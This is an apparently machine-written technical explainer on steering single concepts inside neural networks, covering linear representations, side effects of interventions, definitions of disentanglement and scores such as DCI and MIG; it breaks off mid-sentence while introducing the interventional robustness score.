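# Changing one concept at a time inside neural networks: directions, disentanglement and side effects

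## What it means to change one concept inside a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it with learned weights and a simple nonlinear operation, and passes a new list to the next layer. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies these intermediate numbers, often assumes that a property such as the sentiment of a sentence corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists, and that moving the numbers along that direction makes the network write more cheerfully or more gloomily. If this is right, researchers should be able to turn a model's sentiment or honesty up or down. They also want its other properties to stay the same, but whether they do is a separate question that needs its own definitions and evidence.

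### Activations, concepts and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Every layer then revises each vector using the surrounding text. Researchers call the vector at one layer and one input position an *activation*. In current language models, an activation often has more than a thousand coordinates (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Image models compute the same kind of vector from pixels.

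A *concept* here means a property with two or more values that a network may represent, such as the sentiment of a review or the country a city is in. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. An early sign of it came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matches the difference between "man" and "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the current version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022.

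Tests of the hypothesis depend on a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. In one network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers instead trained probes to identify whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. So a probe may fail only because it was trained on the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis makes sense only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, so not all concepts are directions. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is nearly impossible to refute.

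*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a space of d dimensions holds at most d perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, and the code fails only when both are on and cancel out. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly if both are rare, but the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either.

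A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to unpack such a code. It rewrites an activation x as a few active features out of many, and then rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),  x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, eᵢ is the encoder vector that detects feature i, and dᵢ is the decoder vector that adds the feature to the reconstruction. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Editing the features cannot change anything the network represents in the unexplained part.

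### Reading a concept and writing it

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and two concepts matter, sentiment and formality. *Reading* a concept means taking the dot product r·h of a reading vector r with the activation h. Let the reading vectors be r₁ = (1, 0) for sentiment and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for formality, both of length 1. The activation h = (2, 1) then has sentiment 2 and formality 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

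*Writing* a concept means changing the activation:

h′ = h + αv

where v is the writing vector and α sets the strength. Researchers call this *steering* when they do it while the model runs. An obvious candidate for v is the vector that already reads the concept, so add (1, 0) to h. The result is (3, 1), whose sentiment is 3, as intended. Its formality is 2.6. Sentiment was the *target concept* of the intervention, and the extra 0.6 of formality is a *side effect*. Its size is exactly r₁·r₂, the overlap between the two reading vectors.

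To get rid of it, subtract from r₁ its projection onto r₂:

r₁ − (r₁·r₂)r₂ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The formality reader outputs 0 for this vector, but the sentiment reader outputs only 0.64. Dividing the vector by 0.64 raises its sentiment reading to 1 and gives (1, −0.75). Adding that to h gives (3, 0.25), which has a sentiment of 3 and an unchanged formality of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2. This is an *isolated intervention*, which changes the target concept and leaves a stated list of others fixed. Here the list contains only formality. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a real model to separate a direction for refusing from one for abstaining.

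The repair changed only the writing vector, so the reading vectors still overlap by 0.6. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes this point in general. It gives every feature a representation vector, which enters the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. For clean recovery, each representation vector must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' probes, but it may overlap heavily with the other representation vectors. In the example, the representation vectors are a₁ = (1, −0.75) for sentiment and a₂ = (0, 1.25) for formality, and h = (2, 1) is 2a₁ + 2a₂. The failed edit added the sentiment reader, (1, 0), which equals a₁ + 0.6a₂, so it wrote one unit of sentiment and 0.6 of a unit of formality.

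Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation "a basic type mismatch", since a probe is an operation on activations, not an activation. They treat steering as finding the activation nearest to the original among those on which the probe gives the desired value. Using ordinary distance to measure nearness leads to adding the probe vector. Using the change in the model's output probabilities leads to a different step, which disturbed unrelated outputs less in their tests on the language model Gemma-3-4B. Their argument assumes that the probe captures its concept at every activation, which they concede is "a stringent requirement".

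A probe can also succeed on information that later layers never use, so Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a concept is readable from the claim that the network uses it. Even an edit that changes the answer may not show that the network uses the concept, because the edit might just bias the output directly. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested for this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a small system through a series of moves and write down its state after each one. Then they flipped one bit of the state inside the activation and left the written text unchanged. The model's next state followed from the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, against about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed to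 match. The right standard for having changed a concept seems to be that later computation proceeds from the new value.

### Four kinds of intervention

Most interventions on a single direction have the form h′ = h + δw, where w is the writing vector and δ is the step size. They differ in how the experimenter picks δ. The examples in the table all start from h = (2, 1), where sentiment and formality are both 2, and compare writing along the sentiment reader with writing along the corrected vector.

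| Intervention | Step δ | Sentiment after | Formality after, w = (1, 0) | Formality after, w = (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | a constant, here 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Project it out | −r₁·h = −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Set it to a value k, here 5 | k − r₁·h = 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Swap in the value from another input, here −1 | −1 − r₁·h = −3 | −1 | 0.2 | 2 |

In this linear picture, adding the uncorrected vector has the side effect of moving formality by 0.6δ for every input. The side effects of the other three operations depend on how much sentiment the input had to begin with.

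Adding a direction shifts the network's activations by the same amount for every input. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction using a small set of labelled film-review phrases. They then added increasingly negative multiples of it while a model continued a very positive review. The continuations grew steadily more negative but stayed mostly coherent.

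Projecting out a direction removes the input's component along it. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, lists this as directional ablation. This tests whether the model depended on the concept. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction, classification of real film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance.

Clamping a feature replaces its value with a constant. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes the operation as h + αv − u(u·h), where u is the unit vector along v, which removes the old component and adds the new one. For *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic turned up an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. Clamping can raise a feature on some inputs and lower it on others. For example, setting sentiment to 5 raises it for an input at 2 and lowers it for an input at 8. Duan (2026),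 in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition over clamping to avoid such reversals.

Swapping in a feature's value from another input is called an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the model on a second text, records the feature's value there, and inserts it into the run on the first text. Tigges and colleagues did this for pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment. Their best direction flipped the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Swaps are attractive because the network really produces the inserted value, but it may not produce the whole activation that results. In the last row of the table, the corrected swap lands on (−1, 3.25), an activation that might not occur for any text.

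### What removing the overlap costs

The vector (1, 0) has length 1 and the corrected vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25. For any two reading vectors of length 1 with overlap c, the corrected vector is

v = (r₁ − c r₂)/(1 − c²), with length 1/√(1 − c²).

The required length is 1.25 at c = 0.6, about 2.3 at c = 0.9, and about 7.1 at c = 0.99. At c = 1 no vector works, because the two readers coincide and this layer has only one concept to change. Garg and colleagues prove a related result for any number of features. If all representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and recovery is nearly exact, each feature's representation and probe vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Concepts that overlap a lot can still be separated, but only with longer vectors.

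A longer step takes the activation further from anything the network normally computes, and it is not clear how far is too far. Shih and colleagues tested one common kind of steering vector on one task each in Qwen and Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations with and without the task. When scaled down to that natural length, they had almost no effect. Overlap is not necessarily the cause, but steering can succeed far outside the usual range of activations.

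### Two assumptions

The arithmetic above assumes that the rest of the network reads concepts linearly, with the same reading vector for every input. Duan gives a weaker version, in which a small step αd changes any later quantity by approximately α times the dot product of d with that quantity's gradient, the vector of its sensitivities to each coordinate. The gradient acts as the reading vector but varies with h, so a step that leaves formality unchanged in one sentence may alter it in another. The approximation also gets worse as the step gets longer, which is a drawback of removing overlap, since that requires longer steps. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering has roughly linear effects on behaviour at strengths between −1 and 1, and that these level off at greater strengths. Nonlinearity can also reduce interference.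 Shi and colleagues describe three features at 120° to each other in a plane, where each one's reading picks up −½ of the others, and a ReLU removes that interference entirely as long as only one feature is active.

The other assumption is that the list includes every concept that matters. Suppose the example has a third concept, politeness, with reading vector (0, 1). The original step (1, 0) left politeness unchanged, but the corrected step (1, −0.75) lowers it by 0.75, so the correction has introduced a side effect on a concept that was not on the list. Adding politeness to the list does not help, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Redefining "perpendicular" does not help either, because, as Gao and colleagues note, no choice of inner product makes three concepts mutually perpendicular in a plane. Side effects also occur in real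 models. Braun cites an experiment in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

Thousands of dimensions give much more room, but still a finite amount. The model in which Shih and colleagues flipped a bit has a width of 3,584 dimensions. For a million directions of length 1 in that space, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that an average direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 278. If the total is 278 and is spread evenly, each overlap is less than 0.02. One could reasonably call a step along one of these directions isolated, if the list of other concepts is short and small changes do no harm, or call it a slight disturbance of everything.

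Neither assumption holds exactly in a trained network, so we can't expect to isolate a concept exactly. We don't yet know whether trained networks fit the linear picture closely enough for an intervention to change one concept and keep a stated list of others fixed, within a tolerance set in advance.

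## Deciding what may change and what must stay fixed

Some changes force others, so a researcher can't keep every other concept fixed. Suppose a researcher edits a language model so that it treats Paris as a city in Japan. The continent should then become Asia. The local language usually depends on the country too, but a Japanese city full of French speakers is possible, so the edit could leave the language unchanged. The height of the Eiffel Tower doesn't depend on the country, so it should stay fixed.

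The change of continent is *entailed*, meaning that the target concept's new value rules out the other concept's old value. Language is a *correlate* of country, since the two usually vary together but one can change without the other. The tower's height is unrelated. Entailment can depend on the particular values. For example, moving Paris to Spain would leave it in Europe.

Geography doesn't constrain the arithmetic inside a network, so an edit may well change the country that a model assigns to Paris without changing the continent, even if the new country is on another continent. Someone who wants coherent answers would call that a failure, but someone testing whether the network stores country and continent separately would call it a success. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether an edit should also change the facts that follow from it.

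### Four quantities, two degrees of freedom

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example of an electrical circuit with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Instruments can measure all four separately, but Ohm's law requires V = IR. If I = 2 amperes and R = 5 ohms, then V = 10 volts.

If the current I rises to 3 and R stays at 5, V has to rise to 15. If V stays at 10 instead, R has to fall to 3.33. Both can change, for example to R = 4 and V = 12, but at least one must, so it is impossible to raise the current and change nothing else.

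Temperature adds another constraint, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. With α = 0.004 per degree, close to the value for copper, lowering the resistance from 5 to 3.33 ohms requires cooling the resistor by about 83 degrees, so keeping the voltage fixed changes both the resistance and the temperature. Joshi and colleagues define the *effective dimensionality* of a set of factors as their number minus the number of independent constraints, here 4 − 2 = 2. A thermostat that made temperature and current vary together would not lower this number, because someone could still override it.

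Taking logarithms turns Ohm's law into log V = log I + log R, which is the linear picture of the previous section with three readers in a plane. With log I and log R as coordinates, the step (1, 0) raises the current at constant resistance, and the step (1, −1) raises it at constant voltage. Either step could equally be called "the current direction". Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right set of factors depends on the task, and that nobody can find it from the representation alone.

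The same ambiguity arises when the target is made up of other variables. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine a population in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. A treatment can bring total cholesterol to "medium" through high LDL and low HDL, which gives a disease risk of 80%, or through low LDL and high HDL, which gives 10%. The risk in the untreated population is about 48%, so the same change in total cholesterol can do harm or good. A randomised trial would yield a single figure without showing that it depended on the drug. If risk depended only on the total, the choice of drug would not affect heart disease, though it could still affect other outcomes. A direction for "toxicity" could be ambiguous in the same way if a network represents insults and threats separately.

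### Reaching an effect only through the target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for a clean intervention on a variable X when testing X's effect on another variable Y. The intervention alone must determine X, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, or be caused by anything that does. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path through X. A placebo effect breaks the rule against bypassing X, since patients who take a useless drug may recover because they expect to.

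An intervention is *fat-handed* if it directly changes more than the intended concept. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) uses the term for interventions with more than one target variable. Adding the uncorrected sentiment vector in the previous section was fat-handed because it also added some formality.

To apply this standard to a neural network, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each layer as an equation that computes its activations from the layer before. Setting a neuron to zero replaces one of these equations and leaves the rest intact, but the edit may still be fat-handed with respect to concepts if that neuron contributes to several of them. Conversely, a step along one direction can alter thousands of coordinates but only one concept. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls an intervention *atomic* when it targets a single variable, but what counts as a single variable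 depends on how the researcher chooses to describe the network.

Under Woodward's conditions, an intervention on X may also change anything that X itself affects. In the experiment mentioned earlier, steering towards positive sentiment also reduced refusals of harmful requests. Perhaps the vector contained some of a refusal direction, which would make the edit fat-handed. Or perhaps the network uses sentiment when it computes whether to refuse, in which case sentiment itself caused the drop in refusals. Both cases are equally bad for a user who wanted refusals to stay the same. A better sentiment vector could fix the first, but the second needs another edit that keeps refusal fixed.

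This account has difficulty with entailed changes, since nobody can hold the continent fixed while moving Paris to Japan. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that critics who raise a similar problem make mistaken assumptions about what experimenters should hold fixed. He would not have them control for variables tied to the target by definition or by a similar non-causal relation. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, objects that experiments could not then separate rival explanations. If moving Paris to Japan changes the model's answer about the local language, for example, the cause could be the new country or the new continent. The objection seems right, but a different contrast can often help. Moving Paris to Spain changes the country but not the continent, so if the language still changes, a new continent is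 not needed to explain it.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Much of the work on separating concepts comes from image models, where researchers often know the true values of the concepts, or *factors*, used to generate or label the pictures. They call a representation *disentangled* when each learned variable corresponds to one factor. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits this idea into two requirements. Suppose a model draws shapes from variables z₁, z₂ and z₃, and z₁ is supposed to control size. *Consistency* means that size never changes while z₁ stays fixed, even if z₂ and z₃ change. *Restrictiveness* means that changing z₁ alone changes nothing except size.

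Write g for the model that draws the picture and e\* for a perfect measurement of its factors. Let I be the set of variables in question, and let ∖I be all the others. A prime marks a second random draw of a variable, made with the remaining variables held at their values. The two requirements are then:

consistency: E‖e\*\_I(g(z\_I, z\_∖I)) − e\*\_I(g(z\_I, z′\_∖I))‖² = 0

restrictiveness: E‖e\*\_∖I(g(z\_I, z\_∖I)) − e\*\_∖I(g(z′\_I, z\_∖I))‖² = 0

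Shu and colleagues count z₁ as disentangling size only if changing z₁ affects only size and keeping z₁ fixed keeps size fixed. Neither requirement implies the other. If size = z₁ + z₂ and colour = z₂, z₁ meets the first requirement but not the second, because z₂ can also change size. If size = z₁ and colour = z₁ + z₂, z₁ meets the second but not the first, because changing z₁ also alters colour.

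A side effect is a failure of restrictiveness. Keeping a concept on the fixed list unchanged while other things vary requires consistency. A set of variables is consistent with its factors exactly when the remaining variables are restricted to theirs. So if each variable is restricted to its own factor, each is also consistent with it.

Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two scores across 864 image models, each trained with supervision aimed at only one of the two properties for a single factor. Their theory doesn't explain the correlation, so they attribute it to the models' built-in tendencies. They think it led earlier researchers to believe wrongly that supervision which guarantees only consistency is enough for disentanglement. In a larger collection of existing models, they found some that scored high on one property and low on the other, so both need to be measured.

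### Symmetries that act on separate parts

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from transformations instead of factors. Its example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally or vertically, or change colour. An object that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and the colours also cycle. These transformations form a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The group is a *direct product* of three smaller ones, G = G\_x × G\_y × G\_c, because each kind of change works independently of the others.

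Let f be the map from states of the world to representations. The definition requires, first, that changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it and then applying the corresponding change:

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

It also requires the representation to split into parts, each of which responds to only one of the smaller groups. With two groups, this means

(g₁, g₂)·(z₁, z₂) = (g₁·z₁, g₂·z₂)

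A part may have several dimensions. For the grid, one solution places horizontal position on one circle, vertical position on another and colour on a third. Moving right by one square rotates the first circle by a fixed angle and leaves the other two unchanged.

Whether a representation meets this definition depends on how the researcher divides up the group. For example, a representation that mixes horizontal and vertical position but keeps colour apart is disentangled if the division only separates position from colour, but entangled if it also separates horizontal from vertical position. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful division is given and leave the problem of finding one to future work.

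### One case, four criteria

A fourth criterion is *statistical independence*, which Higgins and colleagues say earlier work was usually based on. It requires the learned variables to be independent across the data, so that p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ). Researchers can check this without intervening or knowing the true factors.

Consider photographs of an object whose orientation is given by three angles, yaw, pitch and roll. Suppose the range of pitch is narrow enough for each orientation to have only one set of angles. Suppose also that yaw and pitch happen to be correlated, because the photographer took most of the pictures from above with the object facing forward. A representation stores each angle exactly, in its own coordinate. The four criteria give these verdicts:

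| Criterion | Are the angles separate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry groups | No | Rotations about different axes do not form a direct product |
| Consistency and restrictiveness | Yes | Each coordinate determines one angle and affects no other |
| Ideal intervention | Yes | A graphics program can set one angle and leave the other two alone |
| Statistical independence | No | Yaw and pitch are correlated in the photographs |

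Under the symmetry-based definition, rotations about different axes don't count as separate parts, because their order matters. If an arrow points along the z axis, a quarter turn about x followed by a quarter turn about y leaves it pointing along −y, while the opposite order leaves it pointing along x. In a direct product the order would make no difference, so Higgins and colleagues would put all of orientation into a single part, which can still be separate from colour.

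The independence verdict has a much weaker basis, because the same representation would pass if the photographer took new pictures with yaw and pitch chosen at random. Shu and colleagues raise this objection to definitions based on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. Under those definitions, even a variable that equals its factor exactly will fail if that factor is correlated with another. Independence also doesn't guarantee separation. Two independent normal variables with equal variance stay independent after a 45° rotation, although each new variable mixes both of the old ones.

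Consistency and restrictiveness are the relevant tests for someone who wants a slider for yaw. Someone who plans to apply many edits in sequence should also consider whether the symmetry definition is met, since the order of the edits may affect the result. Statistical independence seems the least useful of the four for judging an intervention, because it describes how the data vary rather than what an edit does.

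### What still observations leave open

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, argue that still images can't supply everything the symmetry definition needs. The "next colour" action might run from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds contain the same states and can produce the same set of images, so only a *transition*, which records an observation, an action and the next observation, can distinguish them. For a world with n separate properties of at least m values each, their theorem gives at least n·m! − 1 alternative worlds that fit the same images, or at least 17 for three properties of three values.

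Their experiments used a disc that moves around a plane with wraparound edges. A standard model learned the disc's two coordinates from still images, but not what a move does. A second network then learned this from transitions. Representing the moves as linear operations takes four coordinates, two for each original coordinate, because each wraps around in a circle. When the researchers gave the standard model four coordinates, it used only two, while a model trained on transitions learned to use all four. In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) later found that most common methods fail to learn such linear representations. Methods given a limited number of labelled transformations did much better, but Tonnaer and colleagues' own method requires the structure of the group to be specified in advance.

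The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both colour worlds divide into position and colour in the same way, so the example shows that the effect of an action can't be determined from still images, but not that the separate properties can't be identified from them. The same limit applies to text. Sentences about cities show which languages and countries go together, but not what would happen to a city's language if the city changed country. Researchers studying a trained network can at least intervene on it as often as they like and record the results.

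### Writing the specification

A claim to have changed one concept in isolation becomes testable once it states the following:

- **The target change.** This includes the old and new values, and how large a change counts as success. Where the target is tied to other quantities, it also says which of them should absorb the change, as with voltage or resistance, and what values the entailed concepts should take.
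- **The off-target concepts.** Each needs a way to measure it and a tolerance, the largest change that still counts as "fixed".
- **The strengths and contexts.** These are the step sizes and the kinds of input for which the claim should hold.

If cⱼ(x, α) is the measured value of off-target concept j on input x at strength α, and εⱼ is its tolerance, the claim is that

|cⱼ(x, α) − cⱼ(x, 0)| ≤ εⱼ

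for every listed concept, strength and input. Requiring this only on average would let increases on some inputs cancel decreases on others. The contexts matter because the size of an effect can depend on everything else in the system. Raising the current by 1 ampere at constant resistance adds 5 volts in a 5-ohm circuit and 50 volts in a 50-ohm one.

The tolerances can even change which direction is best. In the previous section's example, no step in the plane could raise sentiment and leave both formality and politeness exactly as they were. Now allow each of them to move by up to 0.3:

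| Writing vector | Formality per unit of sentiment | Politeness per unit of sentiment | Largest allowed rise in sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.75) | 0 | −0.75 | 0.4 |
| (1, −0.33) | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.9 |

Of the three vectors, the one that completely removed the formality side effect now allows the smallest step. The best one spreads the disturbance evenly over both concepts and allows nearly twice the rise in sentiment that the uncorrected vector does.

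## Scoring how well learned variables match known factors

Before testing an intervention, researchers often check whether each variable a network has learned depends on only one factor. They can do this without changing anything inside the network if they have data with known factors, such as images from a graphics program or sentences from templates. Several scores measure how well the variables match the factors, but they often disagree because they penalize different distortions of the factors.

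We call the factors s₁, …, s_K and the learned variables z₁, …, z_L. The learned variables could be units of an image model, features of an SAE or the outputs of probes. If z₁ = −2s₂ and z₂ = 5s₁, the order, scale and one sign have changed, but each variable still represents one factor. The same is true of a nonlinear variable such as z₁ = s₁³. The mixture z₁ = s₁ + s₂, z₂ = s₁ − s₂ also contains all the information about the two factors, but each variable depends on both.

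Factors are *identifiable* if the data and assumptions determine them uniquely, up to a stated set of transformations, which may or may not include ones that mix the factors. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves one result about recovering the factors jointly, up to any smooth invertible function, and another about recovering them one by one. A single score usually can't support both claims, and the paper evaluates them separately.

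### Correlation and regression

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each factor with a different learned variable, choosing the pairing π that makes the average absolute correlation as large as possible:

MCC = (1/K) max_π Σⱼ |corr(sⱼ, z_π(j))|

Reordering the learned variables, rescaling them or flipping their signs does not change MCC. Transforming a variable nonlinearly lowers the Pearson version, but a version that correlates ranks still gives 1 if the transformation preserves or reverses order. The mixture above scores 0.71 if the factors are independent and have equal variance. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI, which is described below.

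R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the learned variables explains:

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σ(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² / Σ(sⱼ − s̄ⱼ)²

Here ŝⱼ is the prediction, s̄ⱼ is the factor's mean, and the sums run over the samples. The predictor is usually a linear regression, and the final score is the average R² over factors. Any invertible linear mixture of the factors gets a perfect R², because the regression can undo the mixing. R² therefore measures whether a linear probe could read the factors, but not whether the learned variables keep them separate.

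### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced the three DCI scores when researchers mostly judged disentanglement by looking at pictures. The method trains a probe to predict each factor from all the learned variables and records how much the probe relies on each variable. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of variable i for factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1.

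*Disentanglement* (D) asks whether each variable matters for only one factor. It turns a variable's importances into proportions Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ and subtracts their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, from 1:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,  D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ,  ρᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

The weights ρᵢ give variables that matter little for prediction little influence on the total. *Completeness* (C) asks the converse, whether each factor depends on only one variable:

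Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ,  C = (1/K) Σⱼ Cⱼ

*Informativeness* (I) is 1 minus the probe's average prediction error.

Suppose the factors are size and brightness. Variable z₁ has importance 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness, and z₂ has the reverse. The entropy of (0.9, 0.1) is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

so each variable's disentanglement is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. The scale is steep: putting a tenth of the importance in the wrong place costs almost half the score. A variable with importances (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 1 and scores 0.

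The table compares five representations. Each list gives the importances of z₁, z₂ and so on for one factor.

| Representation | For size | For brightness | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly mixed | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Evenly mixed | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Each factor split over two variables | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
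| Both factors in one variable | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

In the fourth row, each variable concerns only one factor, but each factor is split across more than one variable. Editing only z₁ would leave the other half of the size code unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found this pattern of high disentanglement and low completeness in SAEs trained on two language models.

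Completeness also depends on the number of variables, L, because L is the base of the logarithm. A factor spread evenly over ten variables has a completeness of 0 if there are only those ten, 0.5 if there are 100, and 0.75 if there are 10,000, so the completeness of a small image model should not be compared with that of a large SAE.

### How hard the factors are to read

Informativeness depends on the probe, since a powerful one may find information that a simple one misses. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, therefore added *explicitness* (E), which measures how much probe capacity is needed. They train probes of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plot the loss of each. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest loss that the representation reaches, counted up to the capacity where it first gets there. Then

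E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ\*)]

where ℓ_b is the loss from guessing and ℓ\* is the best possible loss. With capacities 0, 1 and 2, losses 0.5, 0 and 0, ℓ_b = 1 and ℓ\* = 0, the area is 0.25 and the denominator is 1, so E = 0.75. If the simplest probe already does as well as any other, E is 1, even when noise keeps that best loss high.

Taken together, the four scores can distinguish several kinds of recovery. Eastwood and colleagues prove the following for representations with as many variables as factors, where the simplest probe is linear and an importance is zero only when the probe ignores that variable:

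- If D, C, I and E are all 1, the variables equal the factors except for order and sign, once both have been scaled to the same variance.
- If D, C and I are 1, each variable is an invertible function of one factor.
- If I and E are 1, the variables are an invertible linear mixture of the factors.

Eastwood and colleagues tested a linear mixture of the seven known factors in a set of robot-arm photographs. With neural-network probes, the mixture scored only 0.13 for disentanglement and 0.22 for completeness, but 1.0 for both informativeness and explicitness. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, explicitness fell to 0.72 because trees split on one variable at a time, which makes mixtures harder to undo.

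The choice of probe can matter more than the choice of representation. Raw pixels from one set of photographs scored 0.22 for disentanglement with neural networks as probes and 0.84 with random forests. A β-VAE, an image model trained to separate factors, scored only 0.39 with random forests on the same photographs. Few people would call raw pixels more disentangled than a β-VAE's representation, so a disentanglement score is hard to interpret without knowing which probe was used.

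### The mutual information gap

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) needs no probe. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, take the most informative variable and subtract the information in the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(z₍₁₎; sⱼ) − I(z₍₂₎; sⱼ)] / H(sⱼ)

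Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the variables most and second most informative about sⱼ, and H(sⱼ) is the factor's entropy. Chen and colleagues subtract the second variable's mutual information with sⱼ to penalise redundant copies and rotated factors, where several variables each carry some information about the same factor.

The mutual information gap (MIG) doesn't penalise a variable for encoding a second factor. Take two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, that are each 0 or 1, and let z₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and z₂ = 0. Then z₁ determines both factors and z₂ carries no information, so MIG is 1, its maximum, although DCI disentanglement would be 0. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, conclude that MIG measures something closer to completeness. They trained more than 14,000 image models and show two that look about equally disentangled.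 The first has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94).

### Changing the factors on purpose

A variable can follow one factor closely in nearly all the data and still jump when something rare happens. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, designed the *interventional robustness score* (IRS) to catch this. For a variable z and a factor sᵢ, it fixes sᵢ at a value a, sets all the other factors to b, and measures how far the variable's expected value moves:

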